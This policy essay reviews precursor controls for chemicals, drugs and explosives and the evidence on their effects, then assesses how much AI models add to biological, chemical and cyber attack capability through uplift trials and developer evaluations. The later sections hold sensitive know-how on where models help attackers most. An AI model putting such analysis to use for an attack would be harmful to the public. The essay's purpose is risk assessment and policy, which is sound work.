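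Most controls on the remaining trade come from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement between 42 countries and the European Union. In 1984, during the Iran-Iraq war, United Nations investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran, and it emerged that Iraq had bought many of the precursors and much of the equipment from Western companies through ordinary trade. Several governments introduced export controls, but their lists of controlled chemicals differed, so a buyer could order a chemical from a country that had not listed it. Australia proposed that the governments align their lists, and they first met in Brussels in June 1985, twelve years before the Convention took effect.

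The Australia Group's members agree on common lists of precursors, equipment and biological materials, and each member's own law requires a licence to export them. The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Exporters must name the customer when they apply for a licence, and the government decides. When one member refuses a licence on proliferation grounds, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Without that rule, a refusal would mostly redirect the order to a competitor abroad.

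Australia Group licensing also applies to exports to members of the Convention, and some developing countries have long criticised this. They argue that a state that has accepted inspections should be free to buy chemicals for peaceful purposes. Supporters of the licensing reply that membership doesn't guarantee compliance, and Syria's use of chemical weapons after it joined in 2013 supports their argument.

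The drug precursor regime relies more on the importing country. If a government has asked for advance notice of Table I shipments, the exporting country sends it the names of the exporter and importer, the substance, the quantity, and the expected date and point of entry. Since 2006, governments have been able to exchange these notices through an online system run by the International Narcotics Control Board. The importing country can check whether the importer exists and plausibly needs that much, and object if not.

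These arrangements rest on different assumptions about who can be trusted. An importing government usually wants to stop drug traffickers and knows its own companies best, so it makes sense to ask it about a buyer. But in the 1980s the Iraqi government was the one buying precursors for chemical weapons, so a certificate from it would have been worthless. In such a case, the exporting state has to judge the sale itself, with less information about the buyer.

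### Retail sales

The EU's rules on explosives precursors make sellers do most of the daily checking, because sellers see each order and know what normal customers buy. Inspectors and export licences do not cover a person who buys a few litres of a chemical in a shop, and no authority could visit every household.

In member states that license private buyers, the authority considers why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has a criminal record or there is other cause for concern. A licence lasts at most three years. The state examines the buyer once, when it decides on the licence, and the seller checks the licence and an identity document at each sale.

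Buyers could abuse the exemption for professional users by posing as professionals, so the seller must ask a professional customer for proof of identity, the nature and address of the business, and the intended use. The seller can skip this check if it verified the customer within the past year and the new order is similar to earlier ones. It keeps the records for 18 months so that the police can inspect them. Suppliers must tell shops which products are restricted.

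The duty to report suspicious purchases covers both restricted and freely sold chemicals. The regulation's warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the product is for, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller can refuse the sale and must report the transaction, or the attempt, within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open around the clock. Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts and losses within 24 hours. Online marketplaces have reporting duties too, even though they only connect buyers and sellers.

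Sellers' reports of suspicious purchases can catch a buyer who stays below every threshold, which inspections of large plants cannot. But they depend on the judgement of shop staff who may see one real case in a lifetime, or none, and the seller loses money on each refused sale. A buyer with a plausible story who spreads purchases over several shops may give no single seller a reason to call, so the contact point has to connect reports from different places.

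### A lapsed law and unpaid dues

All of these checks need a legal mandate and money, and in recent years two major programmes have lost one or the other.

The US chemical site security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, ran on temporary authority that Congress had to renew. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for an extension in July 2023, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority expired on 28 July. The government could then no longer inspect sites, require them to report their stocks of listed chemicals, including any acquired after the lapse, or make them submit staff names for checks against the terrorist watchlist. Companies could keep their fences and cameras, and the government still offered voluntary advice.

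The OPCW's mandate is permanent, but its income depends on members paying their dues each year. In October 2025, late payments forced it to use up its reserve fund, which covers about five weeks of work even when full. Payments at the end of that month kept it running until the end of the year.

The shortage returned on a larger scale in 2026. In a letter to the US Secretary of State, published in Erath's *Time To Fund the OPCW* (2026), the chemical weapons scholar Gregory Koblentz and 18 other experts put the unpaid American contribution at $17 million, about a fifth of the annual budget. They cited a warning from the OPCW's financial advisers that the OPCW might have to cancel or postpone inspections. By mid-October the United States had paid about 20% of its dues for the year, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary of a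 Washington Post report. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, describes this as a halt in US funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

On 23 November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the organisation's €83 million budget was missing (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters, 2026). She had ordered all units to suspend operational work from 1 December while the OPCW reviewed its plans for 2027 (*ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам*, RIA Novosti, 2026). The shortfall of about €20 million equals 60% of the 2026 verification budget.

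National laws still require companies to file their declarations during the pause. But inspections deter violations partly because nobody knows when they will happen, and since the suspension was announced publicly, every declared site knows that a visit is unlikely for now. The plan for 241 inspections in 2027 was already provisional, and it now depends largely on whether one member pays.

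## Have controls on precursors reduced harm?

The strongest evidence on whether precursor controls reduce harm comes from controls on chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Hospitals, police forces and laboratories record thousands of drug cases every month, so researchers can compare the figures before and after a new rule. Bombings and chemical attacks are much rarer, so the evidence on them is mostly individual cases.

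### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In the 1990s, American methamphetamine producers relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two ingredients of cold medicines. Making these chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so illegal producers had to get them from the legal trade. In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers that were diverting the chemicals. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked what happened to the drug and its users afterwards.

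| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to the original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
| Admissions to drug treatment | Fell 35% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
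| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | |

Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, according to a 2025 systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* A general decline in drug use is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

How quickly admissions return to normal matters as much as how far they first fall. Suppose admissions halved at once and then climbed back in a straight line over 18 months. The average reduction over that period would be 25%, which would prevent as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. That is a real gain from a single enforcement action, but much less than a lasting 50% cut would achieve.

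### What the time-series studies found

In twelve studies, James Cunningham, Lon-Mu Liu and their colleagues examined 26 rules in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They used interrupted time-series analysis, which fits a statistical model to monthly figures and estimates how far the level shifted when a rule took effect. The model allows for trends, seasonal patterns and the tendency of each month to resemble the last. Most of the studies also check whether figures for other drugs changed at the same time.

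*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) collects results on US precursor controls. After a 1989 federal law on wholesale trade in precursors, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 35%. After a 1995 rule, they fell by 48% in California, 52% in Nevada and 71% in Arizona. After a 1997 rule, they fell by 53%, 77% and 25% in the same three states. A 1996 rule had no measurable effect, possibly because large producers made little use of the products it covered.

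*Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) compared the early findings with other data and found mixed support. In 1989, emergency department cases involving methamphetamine fell by 40% nationally, but those involving other drugs also fell, by 25%. The American and Colombian governments had just begun a crackdown on cocaine, so the precursor law probably caused only part of the decline in methamphetamine cases. The declines after the 1995 and 1997 rules were specific to methamphetamine. But after the 1997 rule, drug tests of arrested people showed a decline in only one of the five cities with the highest rates of use.

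The 1995 result is also hard to attribute to one cause, because the new rule took effect in August, soon after the action against suppliers. Cunningham and Liu attribute a 48% fall in Californian admissions to the rule, while Dobkin and Nicosia attribute a 50% fall, largely the same one, to the supplier action.

The most striking claims concern cocaine. In December 2006 the United States began to control another chemical that producers use to process it. The price of cocaine in the United States then doubled, purity dropped by 35%, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Some effects lasted at least seven years. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins wrote that the research reporting these results was either the most important drug policy research of the century or wrong.

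Giommoni gives two reasons for doubt. First, cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, but the studies assume that the rule affected street prices immediately. Second, in July 2006 Colombia appointed a new defence minister, who shifted the country's anti-drug effort from destroying crops to disrupting production and smuggling. Cocaine seizures increased by 60% between 2006 and 2009. Researchers could test the claim in other countries that import South American cocaine, because a shortage at the source should have reached them too.

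The 2025 review covers the whole field, including the studies by Cunningham and Liu. From 11,289 search results, its authors selected 26 studies that met minimum standards of design. These assessed 37 measures, of which 14 were effective and 23 were not:

- Both closures of companies that diverted chemicals were effective.
- Five of the ten measures on wholesale trade were effective.
- Seven of the 25 measures on retail sales were effective.

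The count is a rough guide because it counts the overlapping events of 1995 as separate successes and weights small and large effects equally. Twenty of the studies come from the United States, and seven had a high risk that some other event influenced the result. None of the studies examined how strictly the authorities enforced the rules.

### Fewer laboratories, the same amount of drug

Several retail measures that were judged effective closed small laboratories without making methamphetamine scarcer. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or locked away. Most also required identification. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had just introduced limits with states that had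 not. This is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because changes that affect the whole country cancel out.

They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. The quality-adjusted price did not rise, and drug arrests and positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals did not change significantly. People apparently switched to methamphetamine made elsewhere, mostly in Mexico. According to the 2025 review, a later study by Freylejer and Orr found that the controls more than doubled the cost of production in the United States, but that imports offset 62% to 83% of the price rise that would otherwise have followed.

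The laws still did some good by curbing home laboratories, which produce toxic waste that harms people nearby. But their main purpose was to reduce drug use, and they inconvenienced every buyer of cold medicine. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2024) concludes that the benefits of precursor controls probably outweighed the burdens at first. The balance then worsened because illegal producers adapted, while lawful customers could not avoid the restrictions.

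The long-run figures support that view. American hospitalisations related to amphetamines fell from about 84,000 in 2005 to 55,000 in 2008, then rose to 206,000 by 2015, according to *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs*. Caulkins (2025) reports in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine* that street methamphetamine now averages 91% purity and costs about half as much per gram as cocaine. Midgette and Reuter (2024) suggest that the controls may even have spurred producers to innovate. The controls did not keep methamphetamine scarce, though nobody knows how large the market would have become without them.

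### Fentanyl and the move to unlisted chemicals

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, so its producers need chemicals rather than a crop. The UN drug control system began to list fentanyl precursors in 2017 and had listed seven by January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Producers responded by switching to unlisted chemicals. Some of these are used to make listed precursors. Others are "designer precursors", which chemists create to avoid the controls and which often have no legitimate use.

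The Government of Canada reports that the number and range of fentanyl precursors its drug laboratories identify in seizures have grown rapidly since 2020. The international list grows by less than one fentanyl precursor a year, so it cannot keep up with producers who change their methods whenever a supply is cut off.

One response is to control whole classes of substances. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the very pure fentanyl intercepted on its way to American buyers came from China. The Chinese government put all fentanyl-type substances under control in 2019, and direct shipments to the United States almost stopped. But Chinese suppliers began to sell precursors to criminal groups in Mexico, which made the drug there. In 2023 synthetic opioids killed 74,702 people in the United States, about twice as many as in 2019. Under the class-wide rule, suppliers could no longer avoid control by switching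 to a new fentanyl variant, but the rule covered only the finished drugs and not their precursors.

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has since applied similar thinking to precursors. It keeps a surveillance list of chemicals that are not under international control, and defines its entries to include common derivatives and related substances that producers could convert into a listed precursor. The Board recommends actions on these chemicals for companies and authorities, and it can add to the list without the vote that a treaty listing requires. Formal listing has also become faster. In 2024 governments added two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, according to the INCB (2025).

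The Board's newest assessment of the legal trade is positive. In 2025, more than 190 countries and territories took part in its system of advance export notices, which covered over 34,000 planned shipments of controlled precursors, according to Channel Africa. Diversion of legally produced narcotics remains very low. In March 2025, the system stopped three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control only the previous December, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. The Board estimates that this shipment could have yielded up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses (Mishra (2026), *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*). This figure is not an estimate of lives saved, because the buyers may have found another supplier.

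We do not know whether any of this has reduced deaths. The 2025 review found no study of fentanyl precursor controls that met its standards. Caulkins notes that the average purity of seized fentanyl powder peaked at well over 20% in mid-2023, and American overdose deaths have fallen since then. A shortage of precursors could explain both trends, but so could changes in treatment, in the number of people who use the drug, or in how dealers dilute it.

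### Explosives and the problem of rare events

The evidence on explosives controls is weaker. In 2018, a National Academies committee compared options for controlling American retail sales of explosive precursors. It lacked the data for a full cost-benefit analysis, so it relied largely on qualitative judgement.

The European Union has more experience with such rules. Its first regulation on explosives precursors applied from September 2014, but the attackers in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 all used homemade explosives. The European Commission evaluated the regulation and concluded that it had reduced the supply of these chemicals to the public and helped the police learn of suspicious purchases, but that terrorists could still obtain precursors, partly because member states applied the rules differently. These findings led to the stricter regulation now in force.

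Those three attacks do not prove that the first regulation failed, since there might have been more without it. An example with invented figures shows how little can be learned from a count of attacks. Suppose a country suffers one major bombing every five years on average, and the bombings are independent of one another. If it introduces a useless control, it still has a 14% chance of ten years without a bombing, and the government may claim success. If the control instead halves the risk, the country still has a 26% chance of two or more bombings in ten years, and critics would say the control had failed because there were at least as many bombings as expected without it.

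Even if a control had no effect, the chance of seeing no bombings would fall to 5% only after fifteen years. By then attackers, police methods and politics would all have changed, and any of these changes could also explain the lack of bombings. Pooling data from many countries gives more cases, but they are not independent because the countries share the same waves of terrorism.

Governments can count other things, such as reports from sellers, refused sales and plots that the police uncover, but these figures are ambiguous too. More reports may mean that more people are trying to buy dangerous chemicals, or that shops have trained their staff better. Police may know why an arrested plotter failed to get a chemical, but they rarely hear from someone who gave up.

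### Aum Shinrikyo and Syria

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin. The group bought its ingredients through companies it controlled and built a plant meant to produce tonnes of sarin, but the plant never worked as planned.

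Japan passed a law against sarin within weeks of the Tokyo subway attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention's declarations alone might not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, since people running a secret weapons plant have no reason to declare it. A duty on sellers to check unfamiliar business customers and report strange orders would have targeted the way the group got its supplies. A faster police response might also have helped, because investigators had found traces of sarin production near the group's compound months before the attack.

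No non-state group has since carried out a nerve agent attack on that scale. That may be partly because of the Convention and the laws that implement it. But Aum Shinrikyo was also unusual in its wealth, its trained chemists and how little police attention it received, and one case before the Convention is not enough to estimate how often such attacks would happen without it.

Syria had a government's resources and could decide what inspectors knew. In August 2013, the Assad government's forces killed more than 1,200 people with nerve agents near Damascus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Syria then joined the Convention under international pressure, and the OPCW oversaw the removal of most of its arsenal, about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. This greatly reduced the means of mass killing, which controls on purchases could not have done.

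However, Syria's declaration was incomplete, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. In many other attacks they used a common industrial chemical that is not on any of the Convention's schedules. The Convention's members responded by suspending some of Syria's rights (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Syria's new government is still working with the OPCW in 2026 to account for what remains of the country's chemical weapons programme.

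The two cases call for different remedies. Aum Shinrikyo needed outside suppliers, so checks on its purchases could have exposed or delayed it. Syria's government controlled its own territory and companies, so only other states could check what it reported.

### Conditions for a lasting effect

The drug studies offer the best clues to why some controls last longer than others. They suggest that four conditions help, but nobody has tested each one separately, and the most recent measure in the 2025 review dates from 2010.

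Controls worked best where a few suppliers served much of the illegal market. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the 1995 result to the highly concentrated supply of precursors. In 2007 Mexican authorities moved against a pharmaceutical company accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally. Methamphetamine treatment admissions then fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Past-year use in the United States fell by 35%, and part of that decline remained in 2014. Mexico's ban on pseudoephedrine a year later covered far more people but had no measurable effect in the United States, perhaps partly because the earlier measures had already driven producers to other methods.

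Controls also disrupted markets for longer when producers had fewer substitutes. Methamphetamine producers can change their chemicals, methods and location, and Giommoni and colleagues find that controls typically disrupted that market for between four months and two years. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternative chemicals and are tied to the regions where the crops grow. The 1989 law disrupted the heroin market for two to five years. The longest recorded effect, which is disputed, was on cocaine after 2006, and it followed a rule restricting a substitute for a chemical that was already controlled.

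Slow updates to the rules gave producers time to adapt. The 1989 American law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not in processed form. Producers switched to tablets, which later rules covered only in part, and then to consumer packages, which remained exempt until the mid-2000s. Each switch was predictable, yet closing the gaps took about 17 years. If a regulator covers the likely next source before producers switch to it, it may see no effect in the data, because the switch never happens.

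Finally, national controls lasted longer when producers could not get precursors from a neighbouring country. In the Czech Republic, traffickers responded to tighter rules by bringing precursors in from countries with weaker ones. Arrests and poisonings did not fall, and *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found that organised crime became more involved. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the United States secured close cooperation on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments in the 1990s, but traffickers still found distributors elsewhere. Cooperation has to include the countries where new suppliers are likely to appear, and those countries often have the least reason to take on the burden because most of the drugs and deaths are elsewhere.

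## How much do AI models add to the means of mass harm?

Precursor controls lasted longest where producers had few substitutes for the chemical. The value of a control on AI models likewise depends on how much harder an attack is without them. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is p without a model and u × p with it, where u is the uplift. Taking the model away then removes a share (u − 1)/u of the risk. That share is a third if the model makes success 1.5 times as likely, and three quarters if it makes success four times as likely.

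Marginal risk is the extra risk that one model creates when people can already use everything else, including other models. Suppose one model multiplies the risk by u = 4 and a second multiplies it by v = 3. Withholding the first model removes (u − 1)/u, or 75%, of the risk if no other model is available, but only (u − v)/u, or 25%, if people can still use the second.

How much a model adds depends on the baseline. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Another developer, Reflection, compared its model Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection's baseline is useful for deciding whether to release one more model, but a series of such comparisons can hide a large total increase. If each of five releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before, no single increase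 looks alarming, but the chance ends up about two and a half times as high as it was before the first release.

A good study randomly assigns similar people to two groups, gives both the same task, time and internet access, and gives only one group the model. The participants should resemble the attackers of concern, because a model may help a novice more or less than it helps a trained biologist. Researchers who want to know what a model can contribute should remove its safeguards first. The study also needs enough participants for some to succeed, and a way to check that the result works, since a plan can look convincing but fail when someone tries it.

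### Trials in biology

Few developers had run such a study by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one at Anthropic and none at six other companies. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection.

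Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger trial on computer-based tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer, up to 13 hours for the longest | Internet only | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |
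| Anthropic, April 2026 | Biologists with doctorates, 12 of them using Claude Mythos Preview | A written protocol for recovering a virus, 16 hours | Internet only, and older models | Better protocols than the internet group, but none complete |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of novices | A written plan for reconstructing a virus | Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |

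In a study by Zhang and colleagues, access to models multiplied novices' share of correct answers by about three and a half. The study's headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

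On a long virology design task, the advantage disappeared: novices with models scored 0.53, against 0.58 for those without. The researchers had given participants the published paper that describes the key method. They suspect that models help most with finding the right literature, and that providing the paper removed that step. Model refusals and a missing section in the instructions make the result less certain.

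In Anthropic's 2026 trial, graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the best protocol had two. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a notable capability. Participants averaged 5.6 errors with an earlier model and 6.6 with a newer one that also preceded Mythos Preview, so differences of about one error may come from chance or from changes in how Anthropic ran the trial.

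### From paper to the laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and four hours of practice with AI models, but no instruction in biology. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to work out the methods and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models were the best available in mid-2025 and ran without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology.

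Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the effect is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

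The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The result suggests that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the true figure is 1.4, withholding the models would cut a novice's chance of success at such a task by about 30%. If it is 2.62, the cut would be 62%. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. They did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.

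Both trials used models from about the same period, so better models cannot explain why the computer-based trial found so much more uplift. The models did not lack knowledge either. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) points out that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by watching and practising. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. The models also often proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice can't easily spot the errors. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner, but they requested the right ones no more often than the internet group did.

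Novices also struggle to use models well. Experts write most of the questions used to test models, in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask. In the laboratory trial, heavy users did no better than light users, and 40% of participants with access to a model never uploaded a picture to it. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

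The laboratory result could overstate or understate how much models would help a real attacker. It could overstate the help because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It could understate the help because eight weeks is a short time and models have improved a great deal since. The researchers warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites other work in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a dangerous live virus.

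Greater laboratory skill would not raise the danger in the same proportion, because someone who can do the laboratory work still has to want to cause an outbreak, obtain the materials and avoid detection. Before the results of a trial of laboratory skill were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

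### Newer models and trained users

Evidence on the models of 2026 comes mostly from experts who try to plan a catastrophe with a model and then rate it. Anthropic uses a scale from 0 to 4. A model scores 0 if it adds nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 1 if it is comparable to a junior specialist, 2 if it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, 3 if it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 if it is comparable to a world-leading expert. Claude Mythos Preview received a median score of 2, and no expert gave it a 4.

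In June 2026 Anthropic treated its newer model, Mythos 5, as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company judged that the model did not cross its higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

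Anthropic used the next version, Mythos 5.1, to test whether a model can replace specialist training. The company asked five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled at using AI models, to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical problems the model had missed.

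That advantage matters because the models still make serious errors. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought a model helps users most in the subjects they know least about. One of them cautioned that people may simply miss its errors outside their own field.

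Newer models can save more of an expert's time without yet producing a plan that works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November results for teams that used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

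Most of these exercises are small, lack a control group and come from the company that sells the model. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, urges Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments. No published trial measures how much models help trained biologists with laboratory work, which may be where the risk is greatest.

Some people with scientific training appear to be asking AI models for help with research that could enable mass harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Applicants for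 research grants usually have scientific training, but such a request does not prove that they intend harm.

### Chemical weapons and design tools

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's chemical abilities with two experts and reported no controlled trial. According to Anthropic, two of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. With only three ratings, an average would mean little. Sofi (2026) notes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that developers publish tests of whether their models could enable a pandemic, but typically give no such detail on chemical attacks or on evading export controls on precursors. The uplift from AI is therefore least certain for chemical weapons, which precursor rules cover most directly.

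Specialised design tools raise a different concern from chatbots, which answer questions and help users plan. Design tools take data on molecules or genetic sequences and predict their properties, or propose new molecules or sequences with a property the user wants. The same prediction of toxicity can help a chemist discard a harmful drug candidate or select a poison. One concern in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* is the prediction of how easily a pathogen spreads and causes disease. According to Sofi, the OPCW's working group warned that molecular modelling and synthesis planning software let researchers find chemical pathways faster and with less expertise.

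Design tools help mainly at the start of an attack, when someone chooses an agent. A novice gains little from them, because suitable agents are already known and the hard part is making them. A well-funded team could gain more, especially if it wants an agent that no schedule covers or no detector can identify. It would still have to make and test each candidate, because predictions can be wrong.

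General models are starting to do this work too. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of genetic sequences with measured scores and asked it to predict the scores of others and to design better ones. A biotechnology company had given the same problem to 57 human specialists since 2018. The model scored above the 75th percentile of these specialists in design and above the 90th in prediction. Anthropic regards this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous sequences. Still, a rule that covered only specialised software would miss a general model with the same ability.

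### Cyber attacks

An attack on a computer network requires no laboratory work. A model can write code, run it, read the error message and try again within minutes, so passing a realistic test is closer to real-world success than writing a laboratory protocol is. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it.

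In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in both, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

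The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and nobody knows how many flaws older models would have found with the same budget. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

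Epoch AI concludes that the advance in writing exploits was large, but that the practical gain in finding flaws remains unclear. The model's clearest advantages there were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws are serious. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, sees significant advances in both abilities. Epoch AI's conclusion is better supported because it separates what the model can do from what its users spent.

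The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI cyber capabilities since 2023. Its evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time. Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

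Attackers are already using AI outside such tests. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups, while the previous year's edition discussed the risk largely in hypothetical terms. In September, according to Ortutay, Anthropic said that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can create threats that were impossible a year earlier. We cannot tell from these cases how much the models helped, because nobody can observe how the same attackers would have done without them. Defenders gain from the same abilities, provided they can repair flaws as fast as others exploit them.

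### Precursor, equipment or adviser?

Quantity thresholds and stock checks make sense for precursors because an attack uses them up. A model is not used up, and it can serve any number of users at once. No threshold on the number of questions would distinguish an attacker from a student. Most of the novices who failed in the laboratory trial had access to a model or the whole internet but lacked something else they needed.

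In biology, today's chatbots are closer to expert advisers, and Anthropic words its scale in those terms too. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, points out that a website cannot help in real time when an unfamiliar process goes wrong, whereas a sufficiently advanced model could. How much an adviser helps depends on who receives the advice. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, yet its sarin plant never worked as planned. A group like that could act on good advice, so it might gain more from a model than a novice who cannot yet use a pipette. Useful checks on an adviser therefore concern who is asking and what they are trying to do, which a quantity threshold cannot reveal.

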